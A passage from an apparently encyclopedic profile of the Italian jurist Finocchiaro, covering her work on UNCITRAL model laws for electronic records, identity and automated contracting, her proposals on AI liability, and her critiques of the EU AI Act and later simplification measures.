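The 2017 model law concerns electronic transferable records, the digital counterparts of paper documents such as the bill of lading, a carrier's receipt for goods at sea. Whoever holds the paper bill can claim the cargo, so a trader can sell a shipload of wheat mid-voyage by handing over the bill. A computer file doesn't work like this, because a seller could send identical copies to two buyers and each would seem to hold the original.

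The solution described in UNCITRAL (2017) is to replace possession with control. The electronic record must contain the same information as the paper, and a reliable method must single out one record as authoritative, keep it under control while it is valid, and protect it against changes. A person then "possesses" the record if a reliable method gives them exclusive control and identifies them. For the wheat, the method could be a register that names one holder at a time. The law does not prescribe a technology, so traders can also use tokens or a distributed ledger (a database shared among many computers).

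The group spent ten sessions on this text from 2011 to 2016, according to the UN General Assembly, so Finocchiaro chaired roughly the second half. Bahrain enacted it first, according to eTrade for all's *UNCITRAL*. Singapore followed in 2021, and the United Kingdom and France have since passed similar laws. States can adapt the model freely. The British act of 2023, for example, lets people "possess" an electronic document directly, whereas the UN text uses the concept of control. In 2021 Finocchiaro explained the model law to Italian readers in an article with Luca Castellani, an official in the UNCITRAL secretariat.

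The 2022 model law addresses the problem of knowing who is at the other end, which Finocchiaro had described in 2018. Studio Legale Finocchiaro's *Adoption by the UNCITRAL of the Model Law* traces the project back more than ten years. The negotiation was difficult. In 2020 the United States submitted a paper asking the group to reconsider its approach. The World Bank, for which Finocchiaro works as a legal expert, made submissions in 2020 and 2021.

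Suppose a bank in Milan has to identify the director of a Kenyan exporter. Under the model law, the bank can do this electronically if the method is reliable enough for the purpose. An authority can approve an identification service in advance, or a court can assess its reliability after a dispute begins. A foreign service is accepted if it is at least as reliable as the law requires a domestic one to be. The model law treats trust services similarly.

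The UN has no body like the European Commission to approve identity systems, and in 2019 delegates opposed creating one. The lack of such a body respects the independence of states but gives the bank less certainty, since a service that one country accepts may still have to be proven reliable in another. EU states also need the model law less, because eIDAS already covers most of the same matters.

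The group finished one other project while Finocchiaro was chair, a set of notes on the main issues in cloud computing contracts. The notes offer guidance to the parties and contain no provisions for states to enact.

### Artificial intelligence on the agenda

In 2019 UNCITRAL held a workshop in Rome with UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental institute that works to harmonise private law. Participants favoured adapting existing law and adding a few simple rules, much as Finocchiaro had for smart contracts in 2018. UNCITRAL added automated contracting to its work programme in 2021, and its Working Group IV received its first paper on AI in contracting for its April 2022 session. That summer the Commission formally assigned the topic to the group, which was to collect the existing UN provisions that applied to automated contracts and then develop new ones where necessary.

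When substantive work began in Vienna that autumn, the delegates discussed an imaginary "smart warehouse", whose software forecasts stock levels from sensor data and orders supplies from other companies, according to UNCITRAL's *Report of Working Group IV (Electronic Commerce)* (2022). They also discussed *B2C2 v Quoine*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020. Trading programs on a cryptocurrency exchange had made deals at about 250 times the market price, and the exchange had cancelled the deals. None of the judges doubted that the programs had made valid contracts. To decide whether there had been a mistake, the majority looked at what the programmer knew. This approach resembles the view Finocchiaro held in the 1990s, and it suits programs that follow fixed rules, as those did, much better than programs that learn.

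The delegates made several attempts at a rule on attribution, which determines whose act the program's order is. An early draft attributed the program's output to the "operator", the person who controls the system and benefits from it. But that definition could make a hacker who takes over the bakery's program the mill's customer, since the hacker controls the program and may benefit from it. It could also cover an online marketplace, which controls the software its members trade with but is not a party to their contracts. The delegates therefore moved away from "operator".

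They also disagreed about whether a firm could disown an order caused by a malfunction. Some wanted to allow this if the firm had taken all reasonable measures to prevent the error. Others objected to an exception only for automated contracts, and thought a clear rule would give firms a reason to prevent errors.

The Commission adopted the Model Law on Automated Contracting on 11 July 2024, and UNCITRAL (2025) later published it with a guide for states. The Model Law covers programs that follow fixed rules and those whose output varies. Under Article 7, the parties can agree on a procedure for attributing the system's actions. If they haven't, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system to carry it out, even if the outcome was unexpected. But under Article 8, the other party cannot rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew,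 or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

The order for rye flour therefore counts as the bakery's. If the mill has sold the bakery only wheat for six years and suddenly receives an order for two tonnes of rye, it should probably have telephoned to check, and the bakery may not be bound by the contract. A mill that has never dealt with the bakery has no reason for suspicion and can hold it to the contract. This is close to the result Finocchiaro reached in 2018, because the user is responsible for the program and the program does not need legal personhood. National law still determines the consequences of attribution, including who pays for damage.

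States may take years to enact these rules. Meanwhile, the European Law Institute (ELI) and UNCITRAL have begun to draft model terms that firms can put into their contracts, according to *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*.

Finocchiaro chaired less of this work than her firm's website suggests. Studio Legale Finocchiaro's *64th Session of the Working Group IV, UNCITRAL* announced her as chair for the Vienna session of autumn 2022, but the delegates elected Alex Ivančo of Czechia. The firm's *65th Session of the IV Working Group on Electronic Commerce* announced her again for April 2023. That notice is probably wrong too, because the firm's later *68th Session of the UNCITRAL Electronic Commerce Working Group* (2025) gives 2022 as the end of her term and describes her as the Italian representative. After the Commission gave it the topic, the group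 devoted three sessions to the model law. Finocchiaro did not chair the first and probably chaired neither of the others. As chair she would have overseen only the preliminary discussion of April 2022.

She also continued her comparative work on Chinese law. In 2022 she, Luigi Balestra and Marina Timoteo edited *Major Legal Trends in the Digital Economy*, which covers the approaches of the EU, the United States and China.

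Since March 2025, Working Group IV has dealt only with contracts for the provision of data, according to UNCITRAL (2026). It began with default rules, which apply unless the parties agree otherwise, and by March 2026 it was discussing draft provisions that states could enact. Finocchiaro listed data in 2018 among the subjects that needed new legal thinking, and she now takes part in these negotiations for Italy.

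## Artificial intelligence liability and the EU AI Act

Finocchiaro usually argues that existing law can cope with new technology. Her main exception is liability for damage caused by AI, an exception she explained in *Intelligenza artificiale e responsabilità* ("Artificial intelligence and liability", 2020). The Italian school for the judiciary reprinted the article in *Rapporti patrimoniali e nuove tecnologie* (2024), a volume for judges that she edited with Lorenza Calcagno, Antonella Ciriello and Marisaria Maugeri.

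The article begins with how the law responded to earlier technologies. Of the fields that computers had changed, only data protection received an entirely new body of law. Italy amended its copyright act in 1992 to cover software, added rules on electronic documents alongside the civil code, and left online sales under ordinary contract law.

Finocchiaro's example of a bad new law is a provision on blockchain that Parliament added to a "simplification" decree in 2019. The provision treats a smart contract as a written document only if the parties identify themselves through a process that a government agency still had to define. She objected that it favoured one technology and would slow that technology's spread. The law on electronic documents already covered written form.

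### Who pays when an AI system causes damage

Suppose a hospital's program for reading chest X-rays misses a tumour, and the patient is harmed because treatment starts late. If the program follows fixed rules, an expert can look for the fault, and the program's author or manufacturer is liable under the ordinary rules. Finocchiaro saw nothing new in that case. But if the program learned from a million earlier images, perhaps nobody at the manufacturer, the seller or the hospital could have predicted the result. Courts can still apply the existing rules on civil and product liability, though this takes some interpretation. She thought legislators should design a better system, as participants in the 2019 Rome workshop had also concluded.

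She proposed that the firms involved in the operation share strict liability, which does not depend on fault. She argued that asking whether a program was negligent is misleading, and that searching for the error, though useful to engineers, is expensive and may fail. A fund or insurance could cover the payments. The manufacturer might bear 200,000 euros of the patient's loss and the hospital 100,000, and the patient would not have to find out which of them had made a mistake. Italy already has a similar guarantee fund for victims of uninsured or unidentified drivers.

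Finocchiaro also wanted to apply the GDPR's principle of accountability, so that whoever benefits most from an AI system would have to take precautions and show what they were. This requirement does not fit easily with strict liability. If a hospital can avoid paying for harm to a patient by proving that it took good precautions, the patient may get nothing, but if it has to pay anyway, the proof makes no difference to the patient.

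She did not settle this point. One solution would be to use proof of the error only to divide the compensation between the firms. This would also answer the common objection that shared liability makes a careful manufacturer pay for a careless hospital's mistakes. Someone would still have to look for the error, but the firms would pay for the search, which would take place after the patient had been compensated.

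The proposal also leaves open how large each share should be and how an insurer could set a premium for a risk with almost no history of claims. Finocchiaro made the proposal two years before she joined the board of an insurance company. Insurers would gain customers if the cover became compulsory, but would also have to pay claims that are hard to predict.

### The AI Act as a bid for influence

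In April 2021 the European Commission proposed the AI Act, a horizontal regulation with one set of rules for AI in every sector. Finocchiaro examined the draft in her 2022 article on the regulation of AI, starting with the word "intelligence", which she argued is a metaphor, like "signature". A program behaves as if it were intelligent, but the word leads people to look for an intelligent being behind the program, and then to wonder whether that being has rights and duties.

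She preferred the mathematician Alan Turing's approach of comparing results. If a task requires intelligence when a person does it, a machine that does the same task can be called intelligent, whatever happens inside the machine. This avoids the hidden assumption, but she acknowledged that it makes the subject enormous, because almost any process might then count as AI.

Finocchiaro gave a largely geopolitical explanation for why the EU chose to regulate something as broad as AI all at once. Europe did not lead in AI, although the Commission wrote of preserving its technological leadership. She cited a European Investment Bank report that found the United States and China attracted 80% of yearly world investment in AI and blockchain, and Europe 7%. The EU therefore competed in making rules. It hoped that other countries would copy its model, an effect that the legal scholar Anu Bradford named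 the "Brussels effect". The draft also applied to foreign companies if people in the EU used what their systems produced, much as the GDPR applies to companies abroad.

She also saw an internal purpose, because a single regulation keeps the member states from passing 27 different laws. That purpose is easier to achieve than the external one. South Korea has since passed a law that resembles the European approach in placing special duties on "high-impact" AI, but the United States government has opposed European digital rules. HuffPost interviewed Finocchiaro on the subject in September 2025. Studio Legale Finocchiaro lists the interview under a title to the effect that everything becomes negotiable, "even the rules".

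### Three criticisms of the Act

The draft banned a few uses of AI, such as social scoring, in which an authority rates people by their behaviour. For low-risk systems it mostly required openness, such as telling people they are talking to a machine. Most of the text concerned high-risk systems. It required their makers to manage risks, check the quality of the training data, keep automatic logs and allow for human oversight. They also had to complete a conformity assessment before putting the CE mark on the product, as toy makers do.

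A start-up in Bologna with five employees and a turnover of 2 million euros might sell software that ranks job applications. Such software is high-risk under the Act.

Finocchiaro's first criticism of the draft Act was that its approach was rigid. Under the GDPR, an employer that uses hiring software assesses the danger to applicants and can change the safeguards when the software changes. In the draft Act, the legislator had already decided which systems were dangerous and what to do about them. She feared that rules written for the AI of the time would also govern later systems.

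Her view soon gained support when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, because the 2021 draft had no rules for general-purpose models of that kind. Legislators had to add a chapter on these models before adopting the Act in 2024. Under the Act, a model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a threshold that will become less useful as computing gets cheaper.

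However, the final Act is more flexible than the draft in other ways. The Commission can change that threshold. The draft let it add uses to the high-risk list, and the final Act also lets it remove them. A company can also avoid the high-risk classification by showing that its listed system only performs a narrow task, such as finding duplicate applications. The start-up could hardly use this exception, because ranking applicants normally involves profiling them, and the Act always treats profiling in a listed field as high-risk.

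There is also a good case for letting the legislator decide. A company that grades its own product has a reason to grade it as low-risk. With a fixed list, applicants get the same protection whichever software an employer buys, and the start-up knows what it has to do before it starts. General rules also cover uses that nobody would have regulated separately, such as hiring software, which had no specialised authority of the kind that already existed for medical devices and banks.

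The second criticism was that plans, certificates, notifications and markings cost a small company about as much as a large one, but only the large one can easily afford them. Finocchiaro was particularly worried about the start-ups and researchers on whom Italy depends. The draft offered them lower assessment fees and left member states to provide "sandboxes", in which companies test products under an authority's supervision.

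The final Act goes somewhat further. Small companies can use a simplified form for technical documentation and have priority access to the sandboxes, normally free of charge. The maximum fine for breaking the rules on high-risk systems is 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company and whichever is lower for a small one, so the start-up would pay at most 60,000 euros. But it still has to do nearly all the same work before it can sell anything.

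The first two criticisms are in tension. Finocchiaro wrote that data protection law had once made the same mistake of treating everyone alike, and had corrected it through accountability. But accountability has its own costs, and a five-person firm in Bologna might spend less on filling in a standard form than on deciding for itself how to comply.

Her third and most important criticism was that the draft was meant to protect people from discrimination and other harm but gave them no new way to defend themselves. They would have to rely on their GDPR rights to see, delete and transfer their data. The draft left the rules on liability for later.

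On 28 September 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the harmful result. Finocchiaro thought this too modest, because victims would still have had to base their claims on fault. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

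A new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, closes part of the gap by treating software as a product. For products put on the market after 9 December 2026, a manufacturer has to pay for injury, damage to property or loss of data that a defect causes, even if nobody was at fault. The patient with the missed tumour could therefore claim from the manufacturer, but would still have to show that the program was defective, though legal presumptions could make this somewhat easier.

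A job applicant whom the software wrongly rejects cannot claim compensation under this directive, because it does not cover discrimination or lost income on its own. The final AI Act lets the applicant complain to an authority and ask the employer to explain the software's role in the decision. Neither right provides compensation, so the applicant must still seek it under older anti-discrimination laws and the GDPR.

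This criticism has therefore held up best. Its main weakness is that rejected applicants rarely know that a program treated them unfairly, so they would often not use a right to sue. Checking the software before anyone uses it may protect more people, and the certificates that Finocchiaro found too formal are meant to ensure such checks. She did not want to abolish them, but in 2022 she asked the EU to add a general model of liability, faster remedies against discrimination, and legal ways for data to reach AI systems.

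The last request goes back to the 2020 article, in which she argued that consent does not work for very large collections of data. A company would need thousands of consents and would have to describe purposes it could not yet know. In her view, the GDPR focuses on single pieces of data, when the law should govern the whole flow.

### The 2024 books and their reviewers

Finocchiaro brought these arguments to a wider public in the short book *Intelligenza artificiale. Quali regole?* (2024). It came out around the time the European Parliament approved the AI Act by 523 votes to 46 on 13 March 2024. According to Studio Legale Finocchiaro, the book was in its third reprint by April 2025. She also published a textbook, *Diritto dell'intelligenza artificiale*, in 2024, with a second edition in 2025.

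Scalera (2024), in *I.A.: il "complesso di Frankenstein" e l'urgenza di regolare*, describes the first theme of Finocchiaro's short book as the old fear that a creature will escape its maker, which makes people call for new rules to calm themselves. The second theme is the language people use about AI, such as calling a chatbot an "oracle", its errors "hallucinations" and the tricks that get round its limits "spells". Scalera seems to approve of the criticisms of the Act, and also reports Finocchiaro's warning that it should not isolate Europe.

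Gabriele Della Morte (2024), reviewing the book in *il Mulino*, a magazine from the same publisher, agreed with her that "machine learning" would be a better term than "intelligence". But "learning" is also a metaphor, and "machine learning" excludes programs that reason from rules written by people.

Della Morte was most interested in what to regulate and how. Finocchiaro observes in the book that the Act, although horizontal, ends up regulating specific applications. This is correct, and it softens her objection from 2022. The list of high-risk uses works rather like separate rules for hiring, credit, policing and so on. She also argues that a general law on AI has to move from detailed rules to broad principles, such as transparency and human oversight. Principles last longer than rules, but the start-up in Bologna would find it harder to know when it had complied with them.

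Sabino Cassese, a former judge of the Italian Constitutional Court, reviewed the book in Il Sole 24 Ore on 7 April 2024. IRPA, a research institute for public administration, described his review as covering the questions this technology raises and "some possible answers".

The courts are a good test of her point about language. Della Morte recalls the American lawyer Steven Schwartz, who filed a brief written by ChatGPT that cited nonexistent cases in perfect form, with dates and parties. Della Morte argues that "hallucination" is the wrong word, since such a program is designed to produce plausible text and had done so. A lawyer who understands this will check every citation. Finocchiaro wrote a column about invented judgments in April 2025, a few weeks after a court in Florence had dealt with a similar case. The AI Act treats systems that help judges research and apply the law as high-risk,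 and Italian law now reserves the decision itself to the judge.

### Simplification and Italy's own law

Since 2025 Finocchiaro's columns have mostly been about simplification. In April 2025 she wrote that Europe had a duty to simplify its rules on AI, and in December she called for strategy and vision in law-making. For a Rai Radio 1 programme in March 2026, she discussed Europe as a referee without a whistle, with AI advancing faster than the rules.

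The Commission proposed a simplification package on 19 November 2025. One part, the Digital Omnibus on AI, amends the AI Act. The other, the Digital Omnibus, would change the GDPR and several laws on data and cybersecurity. Finocchiaro (2026), in *Ridurre le norme non equivale a indebolire i diritti* ("Reducing rules does not mean weakening rights"), asked how many rules it takes to simplify other rules, and concluded that a great effort had produced very little.

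She found no substantial change in the AI part, only adjustments such as a ban on "nudification" apps, which create fake nude images of real people, and a new legal basis for using personal data to correct bias. She welcomed the other part's single contact point for reporting security incidents. But the text dealt with anonymisation, which she considers fundamental, only by referring to other rules.

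The amendment to the AI Act came into force on 27 July 2026 and also postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The delay is substantial for the start-up in Bologna, which gains 16 months. The duties were postponed mainly because the technical standards were not ready. Finocchiaro pointed out in 2022 that the Act depended on such standards and gave the bodies that write them a great deal of power. Of her three criticisms, the amendment does most to address the one about cost, mainly by delaying the expense. The new basis for correcting bias may prevent some discrimination, but it gives victims no remedy.

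In the column, she gives two reasons why simplifying rules is so hard. The first is that people confuse it with deregulation and assume that fewer rules mean weaker rights, when protection depends on the quality of the rules. The second is that everyone wants a detailed rule for every case. She argues that in this search for "instructions for use", lawyers stop interpreting the law and accountability is lost among guidelines, codes and recommendations.

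The first point is right in principle, but she doesn't name any rules the EU could safely remove. In the second, she blames the people who ask for instructions, but they have good reason to ask and will keep asking as long as the principle is vague and a wrong guess can bring a large fine.

Italy's Parliament approved its own AI law, Law 132/2025, on 17 September 2025. Its 28 articles cover subjects including health care, work and cybersecurity. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025) advised readers to wait for the government's implementing decrees before judging the law. Finocchiaro was fairly positive, and the title of her October column describes the law as a move towards simplification, above all in health care. For instance, the law allows public and non-profit researchers to reuse health data stripped of direct identifiers without asking every patient for consent again,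 which is close to what she had asked for in 2020.

*Legge 23 settembre 2025* (2025) also requires that users receive clear and simple information about how AI systems process their data, and that children under 14 have a parent's consent to use AI. Lawyers and other professionals may use AI only to support their own work and must tell their clients about it. This limit on professionals is relevant to the liability of people who use AI, the subject of Finocchiaro's January 2026 column, because a lawyer who must do the main work personally would have difficulty blaming the program for an invented precedent.

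The law also lets the government write new rules on liability. Maiello (2025), in *Prime riflessioni sulla delega al Governo nella L. 23 settembre 2025*, examines the power to create criminal offences and raises doubts about how the government might define them, including about the indirect risks for doctors who rely heavily on AI. For civil claims, the government may make it easier for victims to prove their case. Italy could therefore introduce on its own some of what the AI Liability Directive would have done for the whole EU. Patients and job applicants would benefit, but companies would face different rules in different countries, which the AI Act was supposed to prevent.

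### Work for the government

Finocchiaro also advises the government through two bodies. One is the commission on AI for information, at the Prime Minister's office, which studies the effects of AI on journalism and publishing. Alberto Barachini, the under-secretary for publishing, set it up in 2023 with the former prime minister Giuliano Amato as chair. Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who works on the ethics of technology, replaced Amato in January 2024. The commission's first report, in 2024, dealt with copyright and ways to trace where content comes from.

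Law 132/2025 established the second body, the Labour Ministry's observatory on AI at work. Its tasks are to draw up a strategy for using AI in the workplace, monitor the effects on employment, identify the sectors that AI will change most, and promote training for workers and employers. Its remit covers hiring software like the start-up's.
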